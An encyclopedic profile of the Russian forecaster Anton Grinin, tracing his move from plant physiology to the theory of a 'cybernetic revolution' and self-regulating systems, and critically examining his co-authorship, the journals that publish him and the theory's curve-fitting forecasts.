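# Anton Grinin, Russian researcher of technological evolution and the cybernetic revolution

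## Education, posts and the move from plant biology to forecasting

Anton L. Grinin is a Russian researcher who studies how technology has developed throughout human history and forecasts its future. He trained as a biologist. Since 2013 he has published mainly with Leonid Grinin, a philosopher of history, and often also with Andrey Korotayev, a historian who heads a research centre on political instability in Moscow. Their central idea is the "cybernetic revolution", the third great change in how humanity produces things, after the rise of farming and of industry. They say it began in the mid-twentieth century and expect it to end in a world that runs largely on self-regulating systems. These are machines, living systems and mixtures of the two that work, and sometimes make complex decisions, mostly without human intervention.

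### Salt and mustard plants

Grinin's earliest traceable paper, *Comparative analysis of physiological salt tolerance mechanisms for some Indian mustard varieties* (2010), is on plant physiology. Grinin, Korshunov and two colleagues compared how seedlings and young plants of several varieties of *Brassica juncea* cope with common salt. All four worked at the Timiryazev Institute of Plant Physiology of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and Grinin is the first author. The paper appeared in an agricultural journal of RUDN University in Moscow, where one of the four, Vl. V. Kuznetsov, also had a post in the botany department.

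Salt harms plants by making soil water harder for the roots to draw up and by poisoning the tissues, where its sodium and chloride ions collect. Grinin and his colleagues measured leaf chloride and proline, an amino acid that many plants build up when salt or drought makes water scarce. Physiologists have long disagreed about whether a high proline level helps a plant tolerate salt or is merely a sign of stress. The team's English abstract reports an "indirect" relationship between proline and leaf chloride, which appears to be a mistranslation of "inverse". If so, proline in these plants did not simply rise with the amount of salt that reached the leaf.

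Proline content fell after ten to fifteen days of salt treatment and correlated with the activity of proline dehydrogenase, the enzyme that begins the breakdown of proline. If the enzyme became more active as proline declined, faster breakdown would explain at least part of the loss, but the plants may also have been making less proline.

It is fairly safe to assume that the A. L. Grinin of the mustard paper is the forecaster, although none of this resembles the later work. The forecaster holds a degree in biology, and Rankless' profile *Антон Гринин* (Anton Grinin), which draws on the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, lists Kuznetsov and V. P. Kholodova, who both co-wrote the mustard paper, as his co-authors, along with Leonid Grinin and Korotayev. The profile alone is weaker evidence, because software compiles such profiles and sometimes merges two people who share a name.

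### The degree

The Social Studies author page *Grinin, Anton L*, on the English-language site of the Volgograd publishing house Uchitel, gives his degree as "PhD in Biological Sciences". In Russian he is a *kandidat biologicheskikh nauk* (candidate of biological sciences), and he signs that way in the 2025 article *Борьба за новый мировой порядок в демографическом аспекте* ("The Struggle for a New World Order in Its Demographic Aspect").

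Russia has two research degrees, a lower and a higher. A candidate has completed postgraduate study and publicly defended a dissertation. A doctor of sciences has defended a second, more substantial one, often many years later. HSE University in Moscow includes a standard explanation on the pages of staff who hold the candidate's degree, for instance *Sergei Grishunin*, which places it alongside the PhD at level 8 of the international classification of education, "doctoral or equivalent". "PhD" is therefore a fair translation, but it can mislead readers about how Grinin's degree compares with those of his usual co-authors, who hold the higher one. The author note to *Глобальные трансформации Мир-Системы и контуры нового мирового порядка* (2024), "Global Transformations of the World-System and the Contours of a New World Order", which Grinin wrote with Leonid Grinin and Korotayev, lists Leonid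 Grinin as a doctor of philosophical sciences and Korotayev as a doctor of historical sciences.

Neither the publisher's page nor the notes to his articles give the subject of his dissertation, the year and place of its defence, or the university where he took his first degree. The 2010 paper and the institute it came from suggest that the subject was salt tolerance in plants, but this is only a guess.

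### The first forecasts

In 2013, three years after the mustard study, Grinin published conference theses on the future of technology in *Biosfera*, a Russian interdisciplinary journal. Social Studies lists them among his works under a title that translates as "The Coming Cybernetic Revolution: The World on the Way to the Epoch of Self-Governing Systems". In Russian academic usage, theses are the short printed summary of a talk. Grinin was the sole author, and the reference gives a single page, VIII.

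It is less clear how much of their substance was his alone. The same list includes a presentation with the same title, credited to both Grinins. Their joint Russian book *From Biface to Nanorobots*, published in 2015, has almost the same subtitle.

The theory also predates Anton Grinin's work on it. In his and Leonid Grinin's *Cybernetic Revolution and Forthcoming Technological Transformations* (2015), the references for the underlying account of production revolutions begin with works by Leonid Grinin from 2006 and 2007, before Anton Grinin had published the mustard study. Joint works appear in the references only from 2013. The theory's terms were still changing when he joined. *Macroevolution of Technology*, an early joint chapter, calls the third revolution the "Scientific-Information Revolution", which was later renamed the cybernetic revolution.

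His output grew quickly after that. A joint chapter on the cybernetic revolution and long economic cycles came out in 2014. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Historical Process*, a sixty-page journal article he wrote with Leonid Grinin, appeared in March 2015. It covers the technological shifts of the past decades and gives forecasts for the next five decades, with an outlook to the end of the century. An English book, *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems*, followed in 2016.

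Neither the author notes to these works nor Grinin's publisher explains why he changed fields. Biology remained part of his subject matter. The 2015 article covers medicine, biotechnology and nanotechnology in the most detail, and the publisher's page lists evolution and biotechnologies among his main interests. A biologist's knowledge would be useful in such forecasts, but nothing he has published on the subject establishes whether that is why he took them up.

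### The posts

Four institutions appear beside his name in the years since. The first is the Volgograd Center for Social Research, which he gave as his affiliation on the article of March 2015. Leonid Grinin directs it, according to Social Studies' page *Grinin, Leonid*. In the same year the centre stood on the title page of a yearbook, Grinin, Ilyin and colleagues' *Globalistics and Globalization Studies* (2015), together with the Faculty of Global Studies at Lomonosov Moscow State University and a centre for Big History at the Russian Academy of Sciences. (Big History is the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one evolutionary process.)

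The title page of the next volume, Grinin, Ilyin and colleagues' *Globalistics and Globalization Studies* (2016), lists the International Center for Education, Social and Humanitarian Studies instead of the Volgograd centre. This probably isn't a change of name, or at least not a simple one, because Grinin's author page has him at both, as senior research fellow of the International Center and as a leading researcher in Volgograd. The author page is undated. Its list of works runs to November 2025, but the only book mentioned in the biographical paragraph is the one from 2015, so that paragraph may be about ten years old. It is unclear who runs the International Center.

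The third institution is Moscow State University's Faculty of Global Studies (in Russian, the "faculty of global processes"), where Korotayev is a professor. The Russian author note to the 2024 article on the World-System lists Grinin as a research fellow there, as does another from 2025. The English author note to *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging*, a joint book that Social Studies announced in May 2024, lists him as a senior research fellow, according to the copy on the German bookseller Lesehits' page *Leonid Grinin*. The two Russian notes agree and are the better guide to his rank. The English note also shows that he still claimed the International Center as an affiliation in 2024, and it places the center in Moscow.

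It leaves out the fourth post, which both Russian notes include. Grinin is a senior research fellow at HSE University's Center for Stability and Risk Analysis, which Korotayev directs. HSE University's page *Centre for Stability and Risk Analysis* describes the work as monitoring and forecasting social and political change in particular countries and regions, and recommending ways to avoid or overcome instability. At two of the four institutions, the head is one of Grinin's two regular co-authors.

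### From technology to world order

The HSE centre studies political upheaval, and Grinin's recent solo work is closer to that subject than to robots or gene therapy. His 2025 article on demography came out of a project on the struggle for a new world order, funded by the state-run Russian Science Foundation. The motive he gives, which applies only to this article, is that he thinks people who study world politics pay too little attention to population.

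Grinin argues that population change is slow but usually irreversible, and that it changes what a state can do. Birth rates in much of the global North have fallen well below the 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population stable, while Africa's population is still growing. He expects African countries to gain political weight as a result, both as actors in their own right and as places over which larger powers compete. The armed forces of the United States, Britain, France and Japan already have trouble finding recruits, partly because there are fewer young people, and he expects competition for workers to intensify within one or two decades.

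In the same year, Grinin published another work as sole author, the 464-page Russian book *The Struggle for a New World Order*. Burovsky (2026) reviewed it at length in *World Order and Its Future*. According to Burovsky, Grinin treats the world order as the product of at least seven or eight factors beyond geopolitics and economic growth, including technology and migration, and ends with eight scenarios. These include continued American leadership, a world government with total control over business and population, and an unprecedented hybrid order. The book still discusses the cybernetic revolution, but Burovsky cites only four pages, 174 to 177, for its main description.

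Burovsky reviews the book warmly. He objects mainly to its claim that Europe's demographic decline is unprecedented, citing the later Roman Empire, where migrants also replaced a shrinking native population. He also finds the book's idea of a world order without antagonistic contradictions hard to follow. His praise should be discounted somewhat because the review appeared in the *Journal of Globalization Studies*, which Leonid Grinin co-edits.

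### A medal and a list

Grinin is linked to two distinctions, both slighter than they first look. One is a commemorative medal connected with Nikolai Kondratieff, the economist who gave his name to a supposed cycle of about 40 to 60 years in the world economy. The evidence for it is the Social Studies listing of an article that Grinin wrote alone for a volume of the yearbook *Kondratieff Waves*, on how the theory of long waves can help forecast a new technological revolution. The words "Commemorative medal" follow the article's title in brackets, with no awarding body, year or citation.

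The Russian society that promotes Kondratieff's legacy may have awarded this medal, since it published two conference volumes with papers by the Grinins, but nothing confirms this. The medal is different from the Gold Kondratieff Medal, which Leonid Grinin received in 2012.

The other distinction dates from January 2022, when the World Economic Forum placed both Grinins among 50 "foremost global thinkers and opinion-makers", according to Social Studies' notice *The head of the International Economic Forum included Leonid E. Grinin* (2022). (The headline misnames the Forum, but the text names it correctly.) The notice says that the people listed had given interviews about the future of the world for *The Great Narrative*, a book by the Forum's founder Klaus Schwab and Thierry Malleret. The Forum's chairman later thanked the contributors. The list therefore seems to be simply a list of the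 book's interviewees, described in flattering terms. The notice mentions no jury, ranking or criteria, and it comes from the Grinins' own publisher.

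## Co-authors, publishers and journals

Leonid Grinin founded the publishing house behind that notice. He started out as a teacher in rural schools and set up Uchitel (Russian for "teacher") in the 1980s to produce educational materials, according to the P2P Foundation's page *Leonid Grinin*. He later took a research degree at Moscow State University and expanded the firm to sell books in Russian and English worldwide. The page describes him as the firm's director, but that description dates from the mid-2010s, judging by the books listed there. His newer biography, on the World Economic Forum's page *Leonid Grinin*, doesn't mention the firm, so someone else may run it now.

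### What each co-author brought

Leonid Grinin contributed the theory of history to the collaboration. His entry at Social Studies includes a Russian book on productive forces and the historical process, first published in 2000 and in its third edition by 2006. In 2007 he published an article on production revolutions and how to divide history into periods.

Korotayev brought mathematics to the collaboration, as he looks for short equations that fit very long stretches of history. In *Demographic-Technological Positive Feedback* (2026), published in the journal *Cliodynamics*, he compares two curves. One follows the turning points of four billion years of biological and cultural evolution, and the other, which von Foerster published in 1960, follows world population. Both have roughly the form y = C/(2027 − t), where t is the year and C a constant, so y doubles each time the number of years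 left until 2027 halves. The formula gives infinity in 2027, so real growth has to leave the curve before then. Korotayev is also the first author of two articles with both Grinins, from 2021 and 2022, on a mathematical model of how a civilisation interacts with the tribes on its borders.

Anton Grinin's own share of the work is harder to determine, and the order of names helps little. Ten of his articles in Uchitel's journals are credited only to him and Leonid Grinin, and his name comes first on four of them. One case suggests that credit could be given loosely. In November 2020 Leonid Grinin alone signed the article "How Can COVID-19 Change Geopolitics and Economy?", but an almanac chapter with the same title credits both men. Anton Grinin may have helped to expand the article.

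The author pages list no family relation between the two, or between them and Igor L. Grinin, their co-author on the two 2024 articles on artificial intelligence.

### Forty-six entries

The author note to the 2024 book, as reproduced by Lesehits, credits Anton Grinin with more than 100 publications in Russian and English, including two monographs. The fullest list of the English ones is his author page at Social Studies, which has 16 journal articles and 30 chapters in almanacs. (An almanac here is a volume of collected chapters in a numbered or titled series.)

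| Where | Entries | With Leonid Grinin | Of these, also with Korotayev | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Evolution & History* (journal) | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| *Journal of Globalization Studies* (journal) | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| *Evolution* (almanac) | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| *History & Mathematics* (almanac) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| *Globalistics and Globalization Studies* (almanac) | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| *Kondratieff Waves* (almanac) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
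| Total | 46 | 42 | 11 | 4 |

Leonid Grinin co-authored 42 of the 46 entries. Anton Grinin wrote the other four alone, but two of them are the same chapter on self-regulation, printed in two almanacs, which leaves three separate solo works.

Reprints are common in the list. The 46 entries have only 38 different titles, and a few of these differ by only a word or two. One article on population and technology appears three times, once in a journal and twice in almanacs. Under the journals' ethics rules, authors should not submit a published paper to another journal. Reprinting an article in an almanac doesn't break the letter of that rule, but it makes the body of work look larger than it is.

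### Editors who are also authors

Both journals belong to Uchitel, and Leonid Grinin and Korotayev edit them. In September 2025 the other editors of the *Journal of Globalization Studies* were Victor de Munck of Vilnius University and James Sheffield of Victoria University of Wellington. In June 2026 the only other editor of *Social Evolution & History* was Dmitri Bondarenko of the Institute for African Studies in Moscow.

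The *Journal of Globalization Studies* is published in association with Moscow State University's Faculty of Global Studies, where Anton Grinin is a research fellow.

Officially, the two journals follow the same ordinary review procedure. The editors screen each manuscript and reject unsuitable ones without a formal review, though they may ask specialists for informal advice first. They send the rest to referees, who normally stay anonymous, and aim to finish within 90 days. If the reports conflict, the editors ask for another opinion. A senior editor makes the final decision. Neither journal charges authors, unlike the many journals that earn money by accepting papers.

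The rules also cover conflicts of interest. An editor with a "collaborative" connection to an author should hand the manuscript to a co-editor or a member of the editorial board. This is much harder with the Grinins' work than when only one editor knows the author. All three articles that Anton Grinin and Korotayev co-wrote for Uchitel's journals appeared in *Social Evolution & History*. Of the journal's present editors, only Bondarenko could have handled them without judging his own paper, and he would still have been judging the work of two fellow editors, one of whom founded the publishing house. Because the referees are anonymous, an outsider can't check how strictly the editors applied the rule.

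The Grinins' 2015 article on the cybernetic revolution fills sixty pages, which is probably at least twice the current limit of about 8,000 words at both journals. This is a small sign of leniency, though the limit may have been looser in 2015 and applies only "generally" under the guidelines.

The separation between authors and editors is even weaker for the almanacs. Leonid Grinin co-edits *Evolution*, *History & Mathematics* and *Kondratieff Waves*, and he and Korotayev were two of the four editors of the 2016 volume of *Globalistics and Globalization Studies*. It is unclear whether outside referees read the chapters. Almost two-thirds of the entries on Anton Grinin's page are almanac chapters.

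Scopus indexes both *Social Evolution & History* and the *Journal of Globalization Studies*, and Web of Science also covers the former, but neither journal is widely cited. Researcher.Life's *Aims and Scope of Social Evolution and History* gives that journal a CiteScore of 0.7, meaning that its recent papers average less than one citation each over a four-year window, and places it in the third quarter of history journals. Researcher.Life's *Journal of Globalization Studies* places the other journal in the bottom quarter of its field.

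The same two journals have also published reviews of the co-authors' main English book. Goldstone's *Review of 'Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging'* (2025) appeared in the *Journal of Globalization Studies*, and Komlosy's *What Could Happen in the Next One Hundred Years?* (2025) and Harper's *The Cybernetic Revolution* (2026) appeared in *Social Evolution & History*. Two of the book's authors edit these journals, though the reviewers were free to criticise it.

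### Outside Volgograd

The best evidence against these worries is the work published in journals run by other people. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, an Elsevier journal, published two articles by the Grinins and Korotayev. The first (2017) connects the next Kondratieff wave with the cybernetic revolution and population ageing, and the second (2020) measures the growth of technology since 40,000 BCE. *World Futures*, a Taylor & Francis journal, published joint articles in 2021, 2024 and 2025, including *Will Global Aging Change the Rate of Technological Progress* (2024). Leonid Grinin's biographies list his editorships in some detail, and neither journal is among them.

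The two articles in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* matter most because they deal with the core of the theory. Editors with no obvious reason to favour the authors thought it worth publishing. This counts in the theory's favour, although referees can only judge whether a forecast for the middle of the century is well argued, not whether it will come true. The 2024 articles on AI don't have the same support, because they appeared in *Social Evolution & History*, a journal edited by one of their authors.

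Springer's name on a book is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging* (2024), at 614 pages the fullest English statement of the theory, belongs to the series World-Systems Evolution and Global Futures. The American sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn has co-edited the series since 2017 with Barry Gills, Leonid Grinin and Korotayev, according to IROWS's page on him. Two of the book's three authors, Leonid Grinin and Korotayev, therefore help run the series that published it, which is the same arrangement as in Volgograd. Springer and the other two editors may still have reviewed the book strictly.

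The Springer collections have similar ties. Tessaleno Devezas, who edited the Industry 4.0 volume that contains the co-authors' 2017 chapter, sits on the editorial council of the *Journal of Globalization Studies*. *Reconsidering the Limits to Growth* (2023), a report to the Russian Association of the Club of Rome, has at least four chapters that Anton Grinin co-wrote, including *Global Aging* with Leonid Grinin and Korotayev and *Sociopolitical Transformations* with Leonid Grinin and Malkov. Leonid Grinin and Malkov were apparently among the volume's editors, since the bookseller Hugendubel's page for the book includes their biographies.

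Some of the Russian work has also appeared in outside journals. The co-authors published an article on ageing in *Sotsiologicheskii zhurnal* (Sociological Journal) in 2023. Grinin's 2025 article on demography appeared in *Political Science*, a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for social science information. Other Russian articles appeared in *Age of Globalization*, which published the two Grinins in 2016 and 2022. Leonid Grinin is its editor-in-chief, according to the World Economic Forum.

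### From technology to upheaval

Anton Grinin's first two articles in the Uchitel journals, both from 2015, are about technology. The other fourteen date from 2020 or later. Only two of those, both on AI, are mainly about technology, and the rest cover revolutions, population, world order and social evolution.

Ageing is a topic in both periods. The 2017 article includes it in its technological forecast as a force that will shape the next wave of innovation, and it has since become a subject of its own. In *Global Aging in the Process of the World Order Transformations*, Grinin (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how ageing affects politics, and sets out to trace its effects on the future world order. This is the only journal article on the publisher's page that lists him as the sole author. *Introduction. From Past to Future*, which he wrote with Leonid Grinin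 and Korotayev for an almanac, makes the same forecast about Africa's political weight as his demography article, but bases it on economic growth and investment as well as population.

The work on political destabilisation has a different origin, but as with the cybernetic revolution, Anton Grinin joined a project that his co-authors had already begun. Its main idea is the "reconfiguration of the World-System". The World-System is the whole network of states and economies, treated as one unit with strong and weak parts. In a reconfiguration, the balance of power among those parts changes and a new world order starts to form. Leonid Grinin and Korotayev asked in 2012 whether the Arab Spring was the start of such a change. Korotayev later headed a laboratory at HSE University for monitoring the risks of destabilisation, according to Social Studies' *Contributors to the issue*, and Leonid Grinin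 worked there too.

By 2022 Anton Grinin was writing about revolutions himself. He and Leonid Grinin contributed a 74-page chapter on the revolutionary waves of the twentieth century to a Springer handbook, which Leonid Grinin and Korotayev edited with the American sociologist Jack Goldstone, who later reviewed their book. In *The Twenty-First Century Revolutions* (Grinin and Grinin 2023), they treat revolutions as part of the change in the world order and expect a considerable number of them. In an almanac chapter with Korotayev and a fourth author, they also tested statistically whether a state's age is related to its stability, and described the results as preliminary in the title.

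Africa is the newest subject of this research. In November 2025 Anton and Leonid Grinin published "Modernization in African Countries and Destabilization Processes" in the *Journal of Globalization Studies*. In May 2026 Leonid Grinin published his own article on modernisation as a cause of revolutionary upheaval, in history and in Africa today. In an earlier almanac, he, Korotayev and Malkov had looked for demographic causes of instability in modernising societies.

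The most visible recent work appeared outside the Uchitel group. *Donald Trump and Radical Reconfiguration of the World-System* (2026), by Leonid Grinin, Korotayev and Anton Grinin, argues that the World-System has been in crisis for almost two decades and that Trump's new administration has opened a faster phase. It also argues that the erratic actions of the United States are destroying the foundations of its own influence. The paper discusses whether this amounts to a "revolution from above", citing an *Economist* editorial that calls Trump a revolutionary and an essay by the political scientist Stephen Walt that denies that he is one.

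The article appeared in the *Journal of World-Systems Research*, which had already published the two Grinins in 2025. Leonid Grinin and Korotayev do not run this journal, but they know people there. In an editorial on the journal's enlarged board of 21 scholars, Roy and colleagues (2026) thank, among others, Chase-Dunn, who is an editor at Springer with Leonid Grinin and Korotayev. Of the article's roughly 100 references, 28 are to earlier publications by at least one of its three authors. Any citation count for Anton Grinin would need correcting for the group's self-citation before it could show how much other scholars use his work.

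## The theory of the cybernetic revolution and self-regulating systems

The theory these publications share starts from the claim that technology is the most basic reason societies move from one stage of history to the next. *Cybernetic Revolution and Forthcoming Technological Transformations* (Grinin and Grinin 2015) divides history into four "production principles", or broad ways of producing things: hunting and gathering, farming with crafts, industry with trade, and the "scientific-cybernetic" way now taking shape. Each of the last three begins with a production revolution, which brings new kinds of resources, a large rise in output and population, and a more complex society.

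Every production revolution has three phases. First, innovations create a new sector, which exists for a long time beside the old technology. Then comes modernisation, when people spread and improve those innovations. In the final phase, a second burst of innovation brings the new way of producing to full strength. These are the Grinins' dates for the two most recent revolutions:

| Phase | Industrial revolution | Cybernetic revolution |
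|---|---|---|
| First innovations | 15th–16th centuries: shipping, water-powered machinery, division of labour | 1950s–1990s: automation, electronics, synthetic materials, space technology |
| Modernisation | 17th–early 18th centuries: more mechanisation, a capitalist economy | 1990s–2030s: personal computers, the internet, mobile phones |
| Final innovations | 1730–1830s: machine industry and steam power | 2030s–2070s (forecast): self-regulating systems |

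The Grinins start the industrial revolution about three centuries earlier than most histories, which start it in the eighteenth century with cotton mills and steam. Their dating has some support, because historians have written about an earlier wave of European mechanisation since the 1930s. The theory also depends on the early start, because otherwise the industrial revolution would have only one phase and there would be no pattern to project forward.

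The Grinins draw two rules from the completed revolutions. The phases have roughly the same proportions in each revolution, and the field that leads the final phase is still minor shortly before that phase begins. Wool was the most important industry early in the industrial revolution, but cotton led the breakthrough. Irrigation was rare among the first farmers and later became the basis of intensive agriculture. By the same logic, information technology, which has led since the 1990s, should give way to another field in the 2030s.

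### Where the 2030s come from

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, give the figures behind the rule about proportions. They divide each production principle into six phases, the first three of which make up the production revolution. In the three completed cycles, the first phase lasted between 1.17 and 1.31 times as long as the second. They date the first phase of the cybernetic revolution from 1955 to 1995, or 40 years. By the same ratios, the second should last 31 to 34 years and end between 2026 and 2029. They put its end at 2030.

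This result depends heavily on how they date prehistory. In the 2015 chapter, the first two phases of the agrarian revolution last 3,000 and 3,500 years. By 2022 the figures are 2,700 and 2,300 years. With the 2015 figures, the same calculation gives about 2042. Harper's summary of the 2024 book has 3,000 and 2,000 years, which gives about 2022. Nobody can date the end of a prehistoric phase to the century, so some revision is reasonable, but these proportions are too uncertain to support a forecast to the nearest decade.

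The authors also say that the proportions are surprisingly consistent across all four cycles and that this can't be an accident. But the fourth cycle shouldn't count as evidence, because most of its phase lengths are forecasts.

### Thermostats, cars and artificial hearts

In the 2015 chapter, a self-regulating system responds to feedback from its surroundings and works in a wide range of situations. It can choose the best way to operate for a given goal, or at least suggest alternatives. It needs little or no human intervention, with people stepping in only when something unexpected happens or important settings need to change.

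An ordinary thermostat fails this test because it only compares one temperature with one setting and switches the heating on or off. Even an internet-connected model that learns a household's habits has only "elements" of self-regulation, according to Grinin and Grinin, because its range of choices is small. A self-driving car, which Grinin (2016) uses as an example in *Self-Regulation as a Global Evolutionary Mega-Trend*, passes because it has to deal with traffic situations that no engineer listed in advance.

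The Grinins count the artificial heart as self-regulating because it can regulate several quantities, choose a suitable mode and detect an emergency. But it can only pump blood in slightly different ways, and if a narrow range disqualifies the learning thermostat, it should count against the heart too.

Satellite navigation is another example of this problem. The 2015 chapter rates it as a fairly high form of self-regulation because it can find a route from any starting point, although a human still drives the car. In Harper's summary of the 2024 book, it is only an "incipient" example. The definition sets no threshold for a "wide range" of situations, so careful observers could disagree about whether the world already depends on such systems.

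### From stars to states

In his solo 2016 essay, Grinin traces self-regulation back to the first stars and defines it as a system's ability to stay stable and keep its basic properties while its surroundings change. This definition, which an air conditioner easily meets, is much looser than the one he and Leonid Grinin gave in 2015.

Grinin ranks systems by their degree of control, a scheme he takes largely from cybernetics, the study of how systems use information to regulate themselves. Traffic lights follow a fixed programme. An air conditioner compares the room's temperature with a setting and corrects the difference. When more complex systems lose their balance, they try new settings until they are stable again. He calls the highest group "self-controllable" systems, which can learn, make decisions and change how they deal with their surroundings. He puts brains, beehives, states and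 self-driving cars in this group.

Another common feature Grinin finds is that control tends to move into a separate part as systems become more complex. Scattered nerve cells became a nervous system, and the three levels of control in a simple chiefdom grew to more than seven or eight in a modern state. Systems also reuse blocks that have worked before, as genomes do with genes and programmers do with code.

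The analogy works well for animals and machines. A body that keeps its temperature steady and an air conditioner both detect a difference from a target and act to reduce it, a standard idea in cybernetics since the 1940s. The analogy works less well for states, whose citizens have their own aims and often disagree about the target.

Stars are the weakest example of a self-regulating system. A star corrects small disturbances. If its core contracts, it heats up, burns faster and expands again. But nothing in the star stores a target or processes information about it. Grinin accepts that stars have no control system and treats their self-regulation as the simplest kind. If self-regulation does not require information, however, the term covers almost anything that lasts.

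He also mistakenly writes that systems try to isolate themselves to escape entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Organisms need skins and membranes, but a fully isolated organism dies. Living things stay ordered by taking in energy and passing disorder on to their surroundings, as his own example of plants shows.

Even a perfect analogy would give the forecast little support. Grinin concedes that the ability to evolve and the ability to stay stable are "generally opposite trends", though they sometimes combine and produce a breakthrough, so more self-regulation doesn't by itself lead to a new stage. The introduction to *Global Evolution and Global Ageing*, the yearbook that printed the essay, also describes the coming phase of self-controlled technology as the assumption that led to the search for the roots of self-control in the distant past. A history put together this way can illustrate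 the forecast, but it isn't independent evidence for it. Grinin and Grinin (2023) again argue in *Evolutionary Phases of Big History* that cosmic, chemical, biological and social evolution share laws and mechanisms.

### Why medicine should lead

Grinin and Grinin expect seven fields to merge during the final phase, which they call MANBRIC: medicine, additive technologies such as 3D printing, nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and cognitive technologies. The letters are ordered only to make the word easier to pronounce. The 2015 acronym, MBNRIC, did not include additive technologies. *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems* added them a year later.

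Grinin and Grinin expect medicine to come first and link the other fields together. In their 2015 journal article, they use the examples of grain and cotton to work out what a leading field needs. It should sell a basic necessity, help with a pressing social problem and draw in many other fields. It should also meet little resistance to new technology, promise high profits and have plenty of room to become more productive. They reject green energy as the leading field because they expect it to exist alongside older energy sources without replacing them, and robotics partly because of the level of investment and the state of neural networks at the time.

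Medicine meets several of these conditions. People will pay for health whenever they can, and hospitals already use robots, computers and new materials. The Grinins expect sensors that monitor the body constantly, treatment mainly by autonomous systems, artificial antibodies and replacement organs. A successful way of fighting cancer might set off the change. In his own essay, Grinin goes further and writes of "a post-human revolution", in which artificial parts replace more and more organs, and implants improve healthy bodies. He thinks it may be less radical than transhumanists hope.

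Medicine fits two of the conditions badly. The Grinins claim that new technology meets far fewer obstacles in medicine than elsewhere, but a new drug, unlike most software, usually needs years of trials and a regulator's approval before anyone can sell it. The leading field should also still be minor, yet they estimate medical services at about 10 per cent of the world economy.

They can answer that only a new branch of medicine, such as nanomedicine, will lead. This preserves the rule but makes the forecast vaguer. They define medicine broadly enough to include surgical robots, biochips and remote consultations, so a success in almost any of the seven fields could count as a medical one.

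### Ageing as a motor and a brake

The authors expect medicine to surge specifically in the 2030s because of population ageing. Their 2017 article follows the effect up to the 2070s, and later work extends it into the next century. Older people need more health care, and pension funds and health budgets can supply the money for new treatments. With fewer workers for each pensioner, governments want people to stay fit for work longer, and employers want labour-saving machines. *Will Global Aging Change the Rate of Technological Progress* puts the extension of working life at 10 to 20 years. Ageing therefore speeds up technology until about the last third of the century.

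After that it acts as a brake. The authors argue that older people, on average, buy less, learn new skills more slowly and want fewer changes. The authors expect an economy that no longer depends on ever-rising consumption.

The first half of this argument is plausible, since demand and money do steer research, but the second half is hard to reconcile with it. Grinin and his co-authors use Japan as their main example of the brake, blaming ageing for decades of weak growth and falling prices there. Yet Japan is one of the oldest societies in the world, so by their reasoning it should be among the first places where ageing speeds up technology. They never make clear why the brake should already work in Japan but not start elsewhere until the 2070s.

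They are also inconsistent about whether people become more conservative with age. Early in the 2024 article they write that the evidence is "not definitive", but later they call this tendency "a fact confirmed by rigorous scientific research".

### How it differs from similar ideas

Kondratieff waves recur and are much shorter than the cybernetic revolution, which happens once and lasts about 120 years. The theory connects the two by assigning each wave its own set of leading technologies, called a technological mode. In Harper's summary, the sixth wave begins in the 2020s and brings the MANBRIC fields to prominence. Many economists doubt that the waves exist, but the three phases of a production revolution don't depend on them.

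Klaus Schwab's "fourth industrial revolution" covers many of the same technologies, but he counts revolutions differently from the Grinins. His first three are steam, electricity and computers. The Grinins recognise only one industrial revolution, which ended in the 1830s. They treat electricity and the assembly line as later developments of it, and computers as the start of the cybernetic revolution.

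The theory also differs from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea of a technological singularity, which expects progress to become explosively fast during this century. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) finds no reason to expect this. Korotayev uses the same kind of mathematics but treats the singularity as a turning point, after which the pace of change slows over the long term.

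### A curve through 40,000 years

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2020), in *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth*, applied this mathematics to the theory's phases. The longer 2022 version shows the calculations. They used their own dates for the phases as data and did not include patents, inventions or economic output. They measured the speed of technology as the number of phase changes per year, so a phase of 10,000 years gives 0.0001, and the 26 years from 1929 to 1955 give 0.038.

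For the 19 phases that were already complete, the best-fitting curve is

V = 1.55 / (2018 − t)^0.9

where V is the rate and t is the year. The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.98, which means that the curve accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the points. Like Korotayev's curves for evolution and world population, this one runs to infinity, here in 2018.

The authors then add four phases from their own forecast, which take the series to 2080. The new curve is

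V = 3.32 / (2106 − t)^0.98

and R² is again 0.98, although the abstract gives 0.99. This curve diverges in 2106. Grinin and colleagues don't expect infinite growth in that year. They infer that progress will stay slow until the mid-2030s or so, speed up strongly, and then slow down again around the end of the century as the old pattern breaks.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks because the chosen phases mostly get shorter towards the present, and any list like that will fit some steeply rising curve. The four forecast points moved the date by 88 years, to 2106, so that date restates the forecast and can't confirm it.

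The figures also contradict the authors' claim that progress accelerated in the first phase of the cybernetic revolution and slowed after the 1990s. By their own measure, the rate fell from 0.038 to 0.025 in 1955 and then rose to 0.029 for the phase from 1995 to 2030.

Grinin and colleagues point out that two other lists of turning points, which go back billions of years, give similar dates, 2029 and 2027. But they acknowledge that the recent entries in those lists are largely the same technological breakthroughs, so the agreement is not very surprising. Forecasters also disagree about whether this is the right kind of curve. Grinin and colleagues cite Kurzweil for an exponential curve, which never reaches infinity, and Robert Ayres for a logistic one, which levels off.

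### What the reviewers question

The three reviews of the 2024 book, all in journals that two of its authors edit, are friendly, but Komlosy has serious doubts. She isn't convinced that the revolution must happen as the authors predict, and she finds some passages too enthusiastic about technical solutions to social problems. She wants more attention paid to the limits of supposedly self-improving systems and to the people who will refuse or resist them. This objection is strong because the theory is built around phases and leading sectors, with very little about people who might choose differently.

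Komlosy also fears that constant monitoring, even for health, would lead to technocratic or authoritarian government. The authors share some of this fear. By her account, they want societies to agree on rules before self-regulating systems dominate, possibly including moratoria on some research, and they dismiss the wilder transhumanist hopes as myths. She replies that there is little room for such rules and that regulation often speeds up the process it was meant to control.

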